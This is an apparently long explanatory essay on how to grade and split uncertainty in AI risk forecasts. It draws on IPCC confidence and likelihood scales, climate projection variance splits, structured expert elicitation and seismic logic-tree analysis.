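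Bates accepts that his results hold only under specific structural assumptions, and he found just one published model to work from. Structural changes can also lower the estimate. When he later allowed for efforts to make AI safe succeeding before a catastrophe occurs, the estimated risk fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, but Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* cautions that the judges don't endorse every argument in the winning entries. The essay's advice to find out whether the risk is high or low is sound, but 1.6 percent is not a good estimate of it.

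### When only the mean matters

For some decisions, it makes no difference whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory. Suppose the AI system from the start of this section earns its company $1 million in each safe month, and a catastrophe costs $30 million and ends the project. The company can run the system for one month or not at all. Its expected result from running it is 0.95 × $1 million minus 0.05 × $30 million, a loss of $550,000. The expected loss is the same whether the month is a fresh draw, the rate is unknown, or the system is either safe or fatal, so the company should leave the system off in all three cases.

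Only the mean matters here because the company makes a single decision, cares only about the expected result and can't learn anything before deciding. Suppose instead that it can first run a harmless test that reveals whether the system is the fatal kind. If the system is either safe or fatal, the test is worth up to $950,000, because the company can run any system that passes. The test is worth nothing if the risk is an independent chance each month, since no fatal kind exists for it to detect.

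If the company must commit to 60 months in advance, it still can't learn anything in time to act on it, but the mean monthly rate is no longer enough. The company needs the mean over the whole five years, and calculating that requires the second-order distribution. It should expect to lose about $10.5 million if each month is a fresh draw, to gain about $4 million if the rate is unknown, and to gain $55.5 million if the system is either safe or fatal.

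Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, doubts that a single probability is enough even for one decision. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the whole die could have as few as one star or as many as four. Lohn calls 1/6 the "Belief" and 4/6 the "Plausibility", and the gap between them is due to ignorance. Similarly, an expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent might have strong evidence both for and against it or almost none, and Lohn argues that a policymaker needs to know which.

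A gambler who accepts the 1/3 and must bet on the next roll can ignore the unseen sides, but they matter a great deal if there is time to turn the die over first. Lohn's argument is strongest as an objection to accepting the 1/3 at all. Another reasonable gambler might give each hidden side an even chance of having a star, which makes the probability 42 percent. When the evidence is this thin, "only the mean matters" is true but not very helpful, because the mean depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the hidden sides. Publishing the range from 1/6 to 4/6 next to the estimate would at least let readers see how much of the estimate the analyst had to guess.

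## How climate and AI assessments grade their findings

Climate scientists have reported their findings to governments, and their confidence in them, for more than thirty years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member governments, assesses the research in cycles of about seven years. It grades its main findings with terms such as "likely" and "medium confidence". These terms indicate how strong the evidence is, but not whether more research could strengthen it before anyone has to act on it.

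### The 2010 guidance note

The current rules come from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which IPCC authors also used for the Sixth Assessment. A team of authors first grades its evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on the evidence's type, amount, quality and consistency. Several consistent, independent lines of good evidence normally count as robust. The team also grades the agreement about the finding as low, medium or high.

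The team then combines the two grades, where it can, into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement should go with more confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could give different levels to the same combination. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only those two grades. Findings with low or very low confidence should appear only in areas of major concern, with an explanation.

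Sometimes the team can also put a number on the uncertainty, using statistics, model runs or expert elicitation. It can then use a likelihood term:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges have fuzzy edges and overlap, so an outcome with a 95 percent probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give an exact range or a full distribution when they have enough information.

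Six criteria, labeled A to F, help authors choose between these options. The table below applies them to the invented question of how many extra serious cyberattacks AI will cause each year.

| | What the authors know | Example | What they should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous or poorly understood | AI might help attackers or defenders more | Evidence and agreement only |
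| B | The direction, but not the size | AI will cause more attacks | Confidence, if possible |
| C | The order of magnitude | Tens of extra attacks, not hundreds | Confidence, if possible |
| D | A range | 20 to 60 extra attacks | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | The probability of an outcome | An 80% chance of more than 20 | A likelihood |
| F | A full distribution | A probability for every number of attacks | The distribution or its percentiles |

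Under E and F, authors should already have high or very high confidence, so they don't need to state it. They sometimes make exceptions. For example, the Sixth Assessment includes probabilities for sea-level rise that have only medium confidence, with that rating next to the numbers.

Whatever the team reports, it must also write a "traceable account" in the chapter, describing the evidence and agreement behind each main finding. The account can include the team's assumptions and how it reconciled different lines of evidence. This is probably the most useful part of the system for AI evaluators to copy, because it can include information that a one-word grade cannot.

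### Two rules about ignorance

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors that confidence is not a probability. When evidence is weak, evaluators may have low confidence both in the finding that an AI model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work and in the finding that it doesn't. Reading low confidence in the first finding as "it probably doesn't help" is therefore a serious mistake. Likelihood is a probability, so if it is "likely" that the model helps novices, it must be "unlikely" that it doesn't.

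The IPCC's earlier guidance made this mistake easy to make. The IPCC (2005) defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and "low confidence" as about 2 in 10, so a low-confidence finding was probably false. The 2010 note removed the numbers, and the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010) lists a clearer distinction between the scales as a goal. Many Bayesians would object that confidence in a finding is a probability, but even they need to report how much evidence lies behind that probability, which is roughly what the confidence scale is now for.

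The other rule is that authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A fair coin is about as likely as not to land on heads. If a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, a gambler would also bet as if it were 50 percent, but calling heads "about as likely as not" would suggest that somebody had studied the coin and found it balanced. An IPCC author would instead report limited evidence. An AI forecaster who writes "50 percent" because they have no idea whether a risk is real would break this rule.

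### What the scales leave out

Neither scale shows whether more evidence would reduce an uncertainty. The fair coin and the bent coin, which lands on an unknown side 80 percent of the time, get identical grades. For both, heads on the next toss is about as likely as not, and the gambler has very high confidence in that judgment because nobody disputes how either coin works. Yet ten practice tosses would remove most of the gambler's uncertainty about which side the bent coin favors, while the gambler would learn nothing new from tossing the fair one.

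A low grade also doesn't show whether more research could reduce the uncertainty. Evaluators might have low confidence in a finding about novices because nobody has run a six-month trial, and low confidence in a finding about how a society would respond to AI systems that don't exist yet. A funder could pay for the missing evidence only in the first case, but both findings would be graded "low confidence".

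The IPCC came closer to making this distinction in 2005, when its guidance to authors included a table of three types of uncertainty. "Unpredictability" covered chaotic systems and human behavior, "structural uncertainty" covered inadequate or competing models, and "value uncertainty" covered missing data and poorly known parameters. Each type came with advice, such as using a range of scenarios for unpredictable behavior and comparing models with observations for structural uncertainty. The table didn't provide a label for each finding, and it grouped chaotic systems with human behavior, but authors using it had to consider where their uncertainty came from. The IPCC left the table out of its 2010 note. It told authors to consider all plausible sources of uncertainty and warned that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty.

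### Splitting a projection into three parts

Climate modelers separate the sources of uncertainty, but they don't use the graded terms to do it. In *The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions*, Hawkins and Sutton (2009) divided the uncertainty in temperature projections into internal variability, model uncertainty and scenario uncertainty. Internal variability is natural variation in the climate, which would make one decade warmer than another even if people emitted nothing. Model uncertainty arises because climate models respond differently to the same emissions, and scenario uncertainty arises because nobody knows what people will emit.

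These three parts correspond roughly to aleatory, epistemic and choice uncertainty. The match is worth taking seriously because climate modelers arrived at their division by asking what uncertainty could be reduced, and for whom. Hawkins and Sutton wrote partly for the organizations that fund climate research, which wanted to know how much predictions could improve.

Their method starts by fitting a smooth curve to each model's temperature projection. The wiggles around the curves measure internal variability. The spread between different models' curves under the same emissions measures model uncertainty, and the spread between the average curves for different emissions measures scenario uncertainty. Treating the three as independent, Hawkins and Sutton add their variances:

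total variance = internal + model + scenario

Each source's share of the total variance changes with the time horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that internal variability contributes 4 units at any date. Model uncertainty contributes 4 units ten years ahead and 36 units fifty years ahead, while scenario uncertainty grows from 1 unit to 40 over the same period.

| Source | Share after 10 years | Share after 50 years |
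|---|---|---|
| Internal variability | 44% | 5% |
| Model uncertainty | 44% | 45% |
| Scenario uncertainty | 11% | 50% |

Natural climate variability is the same at fifty years as at ten, but its share of the total variance falls from 44 to 5 percent because the variance from models and human choices grows. Perfect models would remove a little under half of the total at either date. Most of the rest would come from natural variability at ten years and from human choices at fifty. Governments can do more about those choices than about natural variability.

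Hawkins and Sutton found that the largest sources of uncertainty in regional temperature predictions were model uncertainty and internal variability a decade or two ahead, and model uncertainty and scenario uncertainty many decades ahead. RealClimate (2009), a blog by climate scientists, explains that scenario uncertainty matters more over longer periods because next year's carbon dioxide level is much easier to predict than the level after 50 years of economic and technological change. Internal variability also matters more for small areas than for the whole planet.

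For rainfall, however, Hawkins and Sutton (2011), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change*, found that internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty everywhere in the first decade, and in many regions until the third. Better models would therefore reduce the uncertainty more for temperature than for rainfall, as Hawkins points out in *Quantifying the sources of uncertainty in projections of regional climate change*. For the same region and decade, research could help a power company that needs temperature projections more than a farmer who needs rainfall projections.

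A statement like "climate uncertainty is 45 percent reducible" is meaningless unless it specifies the quantity, place and date. The same would be true of AI risk. Harm from AI next year might depend mainly on luck and on how well researchers understand current models, while harm in 2040 might depend mainly on what companies and governments choose to do.

The split has weaknesses that AI forecasters would inherit. Hawkins and Sutton count internal variability as potentially reducible over the next few decades, since a forecast that starts from the ocean's actual state can predict some of it. Even in climate science, what counts as chance depends on what the modeler puts into the model. The spread between models also understates how much is unknown if all the models share a mistake. More research doesn't always narrow the spread. When Flavio Lehner and colleagues repeated the split in 2020,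 they often found more disagreement among the latest generation of climate models than among the previous one.

AI forecasters have an even harder problem because they don't have dozens of well-tested models to compare. They could learn very little about the true range of possibilities from the spread between two or three models.

AI forecasters could handle uncertainty about human choices the way climate scientists do. The IPCC has generally refused to attach probabilities to its emissions scenarios. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a review mostly by former IPCC authors, reports that the scientists who wrote the scenarios published in 2000 resisted pressure to name a most likely one. They argued that doing so would mislead people, partly because societies react to forecasts. The IPCC reports how much warming would follow from each scenario. An AI forecast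 could give one probability of harm if governments require safeguards and another if they don't. This doesn't help readers who need a single number, but it keeps them from mistaking a guess about politics for a finding about technology.

### Forty years of work on one number

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide, is a good test of what "reducible" means in practice. Uncertainty about it is almost entirely epistemic, because it has a single value that scientists don't know. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Thousands of scientists have worked on the question since.

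| Year | Assessment | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney panel | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| 2007 | IPCC Fourth Assessment | 2.0–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2013 | IPCC Fifth Assessment | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| 2021 | IPCC Sixth Assessment | 2.5–4.0°C | 1.5°C |

All three IPCC ranges are "likely" ranges, meaning they have a probability of at least 66 percent. Charney's panel did not use that scale, so the comparison with 1979 is approximate. The range halved in the first assessment after 2013, although a reader in 2013 could reasonably have concluded that 34 years of research had made no progress. The range had even widened between 2007 and 2013, because new lines of evidence disagreed with the old ones.

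The change came from combining different kinds of evidence. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical paper on the IPCC's terms, explains that earlier assessments had relied mainly on climate models. The Sixth Assessment also drew on the temperature record, the climates of the distant past and the physics of individual processes such as clouds. Together, these can rule out values that each alone leaves open. If there is initially a 50 percent chance that the sensitivity is below 2°C, and each of two independent lines of evidence would alone lower that chance to 20 percent, then each divides the odds by four. Together they divide the odds by 16, which lowers the chance to about 6 percent.

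This supports Young's point that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. It should also make people careful about what they promise from research. The first IPCC report, in 1990, expressed confidence that research would reduce the uncertainties in climate forecasts. It did, but anyone who put off a decision until the range for climate sensitivity narrowed would have waited 31 years.

*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes a scale, proposed by Scott Janzwood in 2022, that would have helped here. It applies to "deep" uncertainty, where experts don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. An uncertainty is "practically reducible" if researchers can say what evidence they need and get it with reasonable effort in a reasonable time. It is "practically irreducible" if they can say what they need but can't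 get it within those limits. It is "irreducible" if nobody can define or obtain evidence that would help.

Uncertainty about climate sensitivity was arguably practically irreducible for a government that had to decide in 1990. The scale is better than the label "epistemic" alone because its users must specify a date and an amount of effort, though "reasonable" is still open to wide interpretation. The IPCC has not added this scale to its guidance.

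### How authors and readers use the terms

The graded terms work only if authors apply them consistently and readers understand them. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, counted the terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 people who had written the reports or helped authors with the terms. Confidence terms made up 79, 94 and 99 percent of the graded terms in the three summaries for policymakers. Terms for evidence and agreement were still common in the chapters but had nearly disappeared from the summaries.

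The authors interpreted the scales differently. Most thought that likelihood describes the output of a particular model or analysis, while confidence is the authors' judgment of whether the finding is right. One author treated "very likely" and "very confident" as practically the same. A team working on glaciers lowered a model-based finding to medium confidence because the models were simple, but one member said the team had not done this consistently. Other authors said they added the graded terms after writing most of the text.

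Findings with low confidence also tended to appear in the chapters but not in the summary. The stated reasons were that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. These reasons are understandable, but the omissions remove much of what a research funder would most want to read. If an AI assessment worked the same way, its summary would leave out the open questions.

Leaving out low-confidence findings can hide the worst risks. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, recounts that the 2007 assessment left the possible rapid flow of polar ice sheets out of its sea-level estimates, though it noted the omission. A city that plans for the middle of the range will build very different levees from one that plans for the top. The Sixth Assessment handled this better. Alongside its main projections, it published low-confidence ones that included rapid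 ice loss, so planners could test their defenses against both.

The same chapter shows how governments can use careful language for their own ends. Delegates must approve each summary sentence by sentence. At the 2021 session, Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement on human influence, and elsewhere argued against "dominant" because it was not one of the IPCC's defined terms. Germany's delegates, by contrast, asked why authors had attached a likelihood to what looked like a plain fact. An AI company that dislikes an evaluation could make similar objections to any sentence without a grade.

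Grading may also make scientists sound less sure than they are. Herrando-Pérez (2019) counted the grading terms in the physical science part of the Fifth Assessment and found that the average confidence was only "medium". Herrando-Pérez called the tone "remarkably conservative" and partly blamed the IPCC's own recommendations.

Readers also misinterpret the terms that reports use for probability. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability they thought the IPCC meant. In a 2014 study with samples from 24 countries, people's answers were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. They read "very likely" as less probable than its official meaning and "very unlikely" as more probable. Printing the range beside the term, as in "very likely (90–100 percent)", brought the answers closer to the official meaning. AI reports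 could easily adopt this format now.

Wording can also affect how people judge the underlying science. Marie Juanchich and colleagues (2025) compared "unlikely" with positive phrases for the same low chance, such as "a small probability". People who read "unlikely" tended to think the scientists agreed less and had weaker evidence. The IPCC keeps likelihood and evidence on separate scales, but its readers evidently confuse the two. For AI, the problem would be worst with catastrophes, because most estimates are low and "unlikely" is the natural word for them.

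### A range for each level of confidence

Since authors and readers confuse the two scales, Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have proposed a formal link between them. Under their proposal, authors would collect several probability distributions for a quantity and sort them by plausibility. The most plausible ones give a narrow range of probabilities, which authors would report with modest confidence. Adding the less plausible ones gives a wider range, which they could report with more confidence.

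Suppose AI forecasters have five models of the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out a national grid before 2035. The two most plausible models give 2 and 8 percent, and the other three give 1, 15 and 30 percent. The forecasters could then report two ranges for the same probability, "2 to 8 percent (medium confidence)" and "1 to 30 percent (high confidence)". A company planning its insurance might use the narrow range, while a regulator responsible for the grid might insist on the wide one.

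This would improve on a single number because it shows what readers give up when they ask for precision. It is also a rough second-order distribution that readers can understand without mathematics.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC couldn't apply the proposal coherently. Most published distributions for climate sensitivity rest on only part of the evidence, such as ancient climates or recent temperatures, so they don't represent what anyone believes after considering all of it. Ranking them by plausibility therefore makes little sense, and scientists should combine them instead. Even if the IPCC had several distributions based on all the evidence, it would have no accepted principle for sorting them into levels, according to the paper.

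The objection about partial evidence is persuasive for climate sensitivity, but it may matter less for AI forecasts. If five forecasters have read most of the same research, each forecast is what someone believes given most of the evidence. The sorting problem remains, and it may be worse for AI because few forecasters have a long record on similar questions. The paired ranges also would not show how much of the uncertainty is reducible. The gap between 2–8 and 1–30 percent shows how much depends on which models are right, but not whether a study could determine that by next year.

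### The next climate assessment

The IPCC is now writing its Seventh Assessment, apparently under the 2010 rules. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop still cites the 2010 note as its guidance on uncertainty, though the IPCC has not formally endorsed the document. The IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of the physical science report between August 10 and October 2.

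*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* recommends new guidance that would help readers choose a strategy as well as grade the knowledge. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch and colleagues (2026) want authors to base their confidence on systematic reviews where possible, so that others could repeat the assessment and reach the same grade.

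The workshop material also refers to GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate evidence. Assessors typically check for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. GRADE doesn't label uncertainty as reducible either, but it comes closer to doing so than the IPCC's scales because assessors record why the evidence is weak. A larger study of the same kind should reduce imprecision, but it won't reduce indirectness, which means that the studies looked at different people or conditions from the ones that matter.

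### The international AI reports

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an IPCC assessment for AI. More than 100 experts write it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition describes what the experts know about AI capabilities, risks and safeguards, and points out gaps in the evidence. The report has no counterpart to the IPCC's two scales, so the experts express the strength of a finding in ordinary prose. This is flexible and easy to read, but a reader can't easily tell whether two cautious sentences are equally cautious.

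The report's best-known idea about uncertainty is the "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful if they act early, or be unprepared for serious harm if they wait.

How bad this dilemma is depends on the kind of uncertainty the government faces. If the missing evidence is a six-month trial with novices, the government knows how long it would have to wait and would probably learn something useful, so it can compare six months of exposure to the risk with the harm a bad rule would do. If the outcome depends on what rival companies will decide in three years, waiting six months for a study would help almost not at all. The government might as well choose rules that work tolerably well whatever the companies decide, or rules that change their decisions. A list of evidence gaps is therefore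 much more useful if it says what would fill each gap and how long that would take.

The 2026 edition emphasizes that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how AI systems behave in actual use. In GRADE's terms, this is mostly indirectness, so running more of the same tests would make the scores more precise but no more relevant to actual use.

The United Nations has also created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report in July 2026. Like the IPCC, it must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Unlike the IPCC, it reports every year, so it could state which gaps it expects research to narrow by the next report, and then check. After a few years, readers would know how far to trust its predictions about which uncertainties are reducible, whereas climate scientists needed decades to learn this about climate sensitivity.

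A 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms. AI researchers use "likely" to mean many different things, and a shared table would at least give the word the same numerical meaning for all of them. The rule against using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance would also help, because people in the field often say "50–50" about things that nobody has studied.

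But the likelihood scale is too coarse at the low end for AI catastrophes. Carlsmith's 5 percent and Bates's 1.6 percent would both be "very unlikely", and so would one in a million. The difference between 5 percent and one in a million could decide whether a government allows a technology. Climate planners have a milder version of this problem. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* gives the example of an extreme flood that scientists call "extremely unlikely", an additional IPCC term for 0 to 5 percent. River managers might respond very differently to a 1 percent chance than to a 5 percent chance.

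AI assessors would do better to borrow the IPCC's confidence scale and traceable account, and to write probabilities as numbers. They would also have to say whether further research could reduce the uncertainty, which the IPCC leaves out. For example, evaluators could report low confidence that a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, explain that the only evidence comes from written tests, and add that a six-month trial could raise the grade.

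## How expert elicitation separates the two

To judge how far research could reduce an uncertainty, evaluators usually have to ask experts. Engineers and climate scientists have used this method, called expert elicitation, to obtain probabilities for decades. A few have also asked experts to predict how much their estimates would change with more research, which is the closest precedent for labeling the uncertainty in AI risk estimates as reducible or irreducible.

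### Asking the question

Suppose a power company wants to know how hard earthquakes might shake a planned nuclear plant. Experts asked "Will there be a dangerous earthquake?" may disagree about what counts as dangerous. To avoid this, elicitors use a "clarity test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. For example, "Will ground acceleration at the site exceed 0.2 g (20% of the acceleration due to gravity) within 50 years?" passes.

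The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009), whose lead author was the engineer M. Granger Morgan, recommends choosing experts from every relevant discipline and school of thought. Unlike an opinion poll, an elicitation needs to capture minority views, because a lone dissenter may be right.

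Interviewers then try to reduce overconfidence. Some begin with a general-knowledge quiz, which shows experts how often the true answer falls outside their ranges. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, this training has little if any effect. Asking experts how the true value could be far above or below their range helps more. Interviewers therefore usually ask for the highest and lowest plausible values first, propose something more extreme, and ask whether the expert can explain how it could happen. If so, the expert should consider a wider range. The interviewer asks about the middle of the range last, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

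*The use of probability elicitation in the high-level nuclear waste regulation program* describes a typical elicitation. Five climatologists estimated the future climate near Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a proposed site for nuclear waste. In separate interviews, each gave a probability distribution for every climate variable at seven future dates. They used the fractile technique, in which an expert names the values that a variable has, for example, a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below.

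Experts can learn from each other's evidence, but groups also tend to agree too quickly and become too sure of themselves. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program suggests that experts discuss the evidence and then give their estimates separately. Discussion can also make experts less certain, as *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* (2017) found in a study of risks to bays in New Zealand.

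The last step is to combine the estimates, usually by averaging the distributions. When schools of thought barely overlap, the U.S. Climate Change Science Program prefers to keep them separate and repeat the analysis for each, so that decision makers can see whether the disagreement matters. A consensus can hide much of this disagreement. In one elicitation, 24 experts estimated how much airborne particles affect the planet's energy balance, and 13 gave a lower limit below the range in the IPCC's 2007 report, while 7 gave an upper limit above it.

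### Testing the experts

A plain average gives equal weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well and experts who don't. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's "classical model", which dates from the 1980s, is meant to correct this with test questions. The questions come from the experts' own field, and the people running the study know the answers or will know them soon. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the approach as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis.

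For each question, an expert typically gives three values, which they think the answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. A well-calibrated expert should expect the intervals to contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers, or 1, 9, 9 and 1 answers out of 20 questions.

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke calculates it using the chi-square distribution:

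*C* = P(χ² ≥ 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*))

Here *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the expected share of answers in an interval, *s* is the actual share, and the sum is over the four intervals. The chi-square distribution has three degrees of freedom.

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are, compared with an even spread of probability over a wide range. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the information score and the calibration score. If the calibration score is below a cutoff, the weight is zero.

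For example, the correct answers to 20 questions might fall into a cautious expert's four intervals 1, 8, 10 and 1 times, for a calibration score of 0.97. A bolder expert gives much narrower ranges, and the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight answers fall outside the bolder expert's 90 percent ranges, when only about two should, so the calibration score is only 0.006. Even if the bolder expert's information score is twice as high, the cautious expert gets about 99 percent of the weight.

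Such tests are worth running because many experts fail them. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications and found that fewer than one-third of the experts were statistically accurate.

It is less clear how much the weights improve the combined estimate. Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 cases, and performance weights scored higher in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. This is a serious objection because giving more weight to experts who did well on a set of questions should improve the combined score on those questions.

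*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tries to answer the objection by setting the weights on some of the test questions and scoring them on the rest. Performance weights still scored higher. However, researchers can rarely check the weights against the questions an elicitation was meant to answer, because those answers usually arrive decades later or never.

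Critics also doubt that a short quiz can identify good experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights performed about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. It also cites Bolger and Rowe, who consider ten test questions too few and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

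*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts answering 20 test questions. The classical model usually sets its cutoff to maximize the combined score. In the simulation, this gave almost all the weight to one or two experts and did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Without the optimization, the error score was 13 to 19 percent lower than with equal weights. Performance weights are therefore probably a modest improvement if the analyst doesn't tune them too closely to the test questions. Suitable questions would be harder to find for AI risks, because an expert who predicts next year's models well may still judge the risk of catastrophe poorly.

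### The same range for different reasons

Even a perfectly calibrated expert can give an estimate that mixes reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Two seismologists might both give a 90 percent probability that a fault will produce between 5 and 15 earthquakes in the next century. One is sure that the average is 10 per century but thinks that the earthquakes come at random. The other thinks that they come at regular intervals but doesn't know whether the interval is closer to 7 years or to 20. Research could remove nearly all of the second seismologist's uncertainty but none of the first's. The classical model can't distinguish these two cases because it uses only the experts' ranges, which are identical.

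An interviewer can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by also asking for the average number of earthquakes per century over the next 10,000 years, assuming the fault doesn't change. Luck nearly averages out over such a long period, so the seismologist who is sure of the rate should answer "between 9.5 and 10.5", while the one who is unsure of it should still answer "between 5 and 15". The equivalent question for an AI agent is how many times it would break a rule in 10,000 runs.

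Asking experts for a long-run average is better than asking how uncertain they are about the "true probability". The U.S. Climate Change Science Program argues that there is no true probability, since a probability is itself a way to express uncertainty, and that second-order distributions (probability distributions over a probability) rarely add anything useful. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) recommends asking about quantities that the expert might observe directly. A seismologist can't observe a fault for 10,000 years, but can picture and count the earthquakes that the question is about.

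The U.S. Climate Change Science Program also doubts that the aleatory/epistemic distinction is of much use in climate work, because most important uncertainties combine the two. It advises against second-order distributions (probability distributions over probabilities), with one exception. If a leading specialist and a relative beginner both give an event a 30 percent chance, the specialist should have a narrow distribution around that number and the beginner a broad one.

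Analysts of buried waste have separated the two kinds of uncertainty in practice, and Stephen Hora's 1996 paper on eliciting them uses an example from hazardous waste management. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes the separation for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The analysts treated disruptions of the site over 10,000 years as chance events and their doubts about the right model inputs as missing knowledge. They gave each uncertain input its own distribution.

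### Rival models and random earthquakes

The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) made separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty central to its 1997 guide. In the guide's most elaborate procedure, scientists defend their favorite models in front of a panel of experts, who evaluate all the models and then estimate what the informed scientific community as a whole believes. A "technical facilitator/integrator" interviews the experts, runs the discussions and combines the results. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, the procedure takes weeks or more of the experts' time.

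The panel makes each rival model a branch of a "logic tree" and gives it a weight. Within each branch, earthquakes still happen at random. Suppose the panel considers two models of the faults near the plant. In the quiet model, a large earthquake occurs once every 1,000 years on average, and in the active model once every 100 years. The panel gives the quiet model a weight of 70 percent and the active model 30 percent. In both models, a large earthquake has a 50 percent chance of shaking the plant harder than 0.2 g and a 10 percent chance of shaking it harder than 0.5 g.

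| Event within 50 years | Quiet model | Active model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any large earthquake | 4.9% | 39% | 15% |
| Shaking above 0.2 g | 2.5% | 22% | 8.4% |
| Shaking above 0.5 g | 0.5% | 4.9% | 1.8% |

A real study has many more uncertain inputs, so analysts use a nested simulation, which is one loop of calculations inside another. The outer loop draws a value for everything that is fixed but unknown. Here it picks the quiet model 70 percent of the time and the active model 30 percent. The inner loop keeps that choice and simulates chance events, for example by generating 10,000 random histories of the next 50 years. The share of histories with shaking above each level gives one risk curve. The outer loop then draws again, and the inner loop produces another curve.

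After 1,000 outer draws, the analyst has 1,000 curves, about 700 close to the quiet model's figures and about 300 close to the active model's. If the panel had considered a continuous range of earthquake rates, the curves would fan out instead of forming two clusters.

Each curve shows how likely different outcomes are if one set of assumptions is true, and the spread between the curves comes from not knowing which set is true. Geologists who studied the faults could find out which curve is right, but they still couldn't say whether a large earthquake will strike within 50 years.

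Analysts often summarize the curves by their mean or median, which can be very different. Here the median chance of shaking above 0.2 g is 2.5 percent, and the mean is 8.4 percent. The median is low because more than half of the curves come from the quiet model, so a company that used it would ignore the active model.

### How people misread the curves

*On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that people can misread the bounds from a nested simulation. For the nuclear plant, an analyst might report a chance of 8.4 percent, "with an upper bound of 22 percent". The 22 percent is the risk if the active model is right. A reader could mistake it for the risk if the plant is unlucky, but every curve already includes bad luck. Another reader might treat the upper bound as a cautious estimate of the actual risk, and so plan as if the active model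 were certain.

The spread between the curves also depends on how detailed the model is, a choice the reader may not see. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a review of SSHAC's guide, compares two ways of modeling earthquakes in the eastern United States. One treats earthquakes as random events within a region, while the other represents individual faults whose number, location and extent are uncertain. The mean risk is about the same for both, since little is known about those faults. But much more of the uncertainty in the detailed model is epistemic, so its curves are much further apart and its median is different.

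The National Academies also found that SSHAC had not given a clear rationale for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. They suggested publishing each expert's mean curve instead. This avoids the problem because an expert's mean doesn't depend on how that expert divides the uncertainty. The differences between experts also give a rough idea of how far new evidence might move the consensus. The reviewers admitted this estimate is only a substitute, since it assumes the evidence will eventually prove one of the present experts right.

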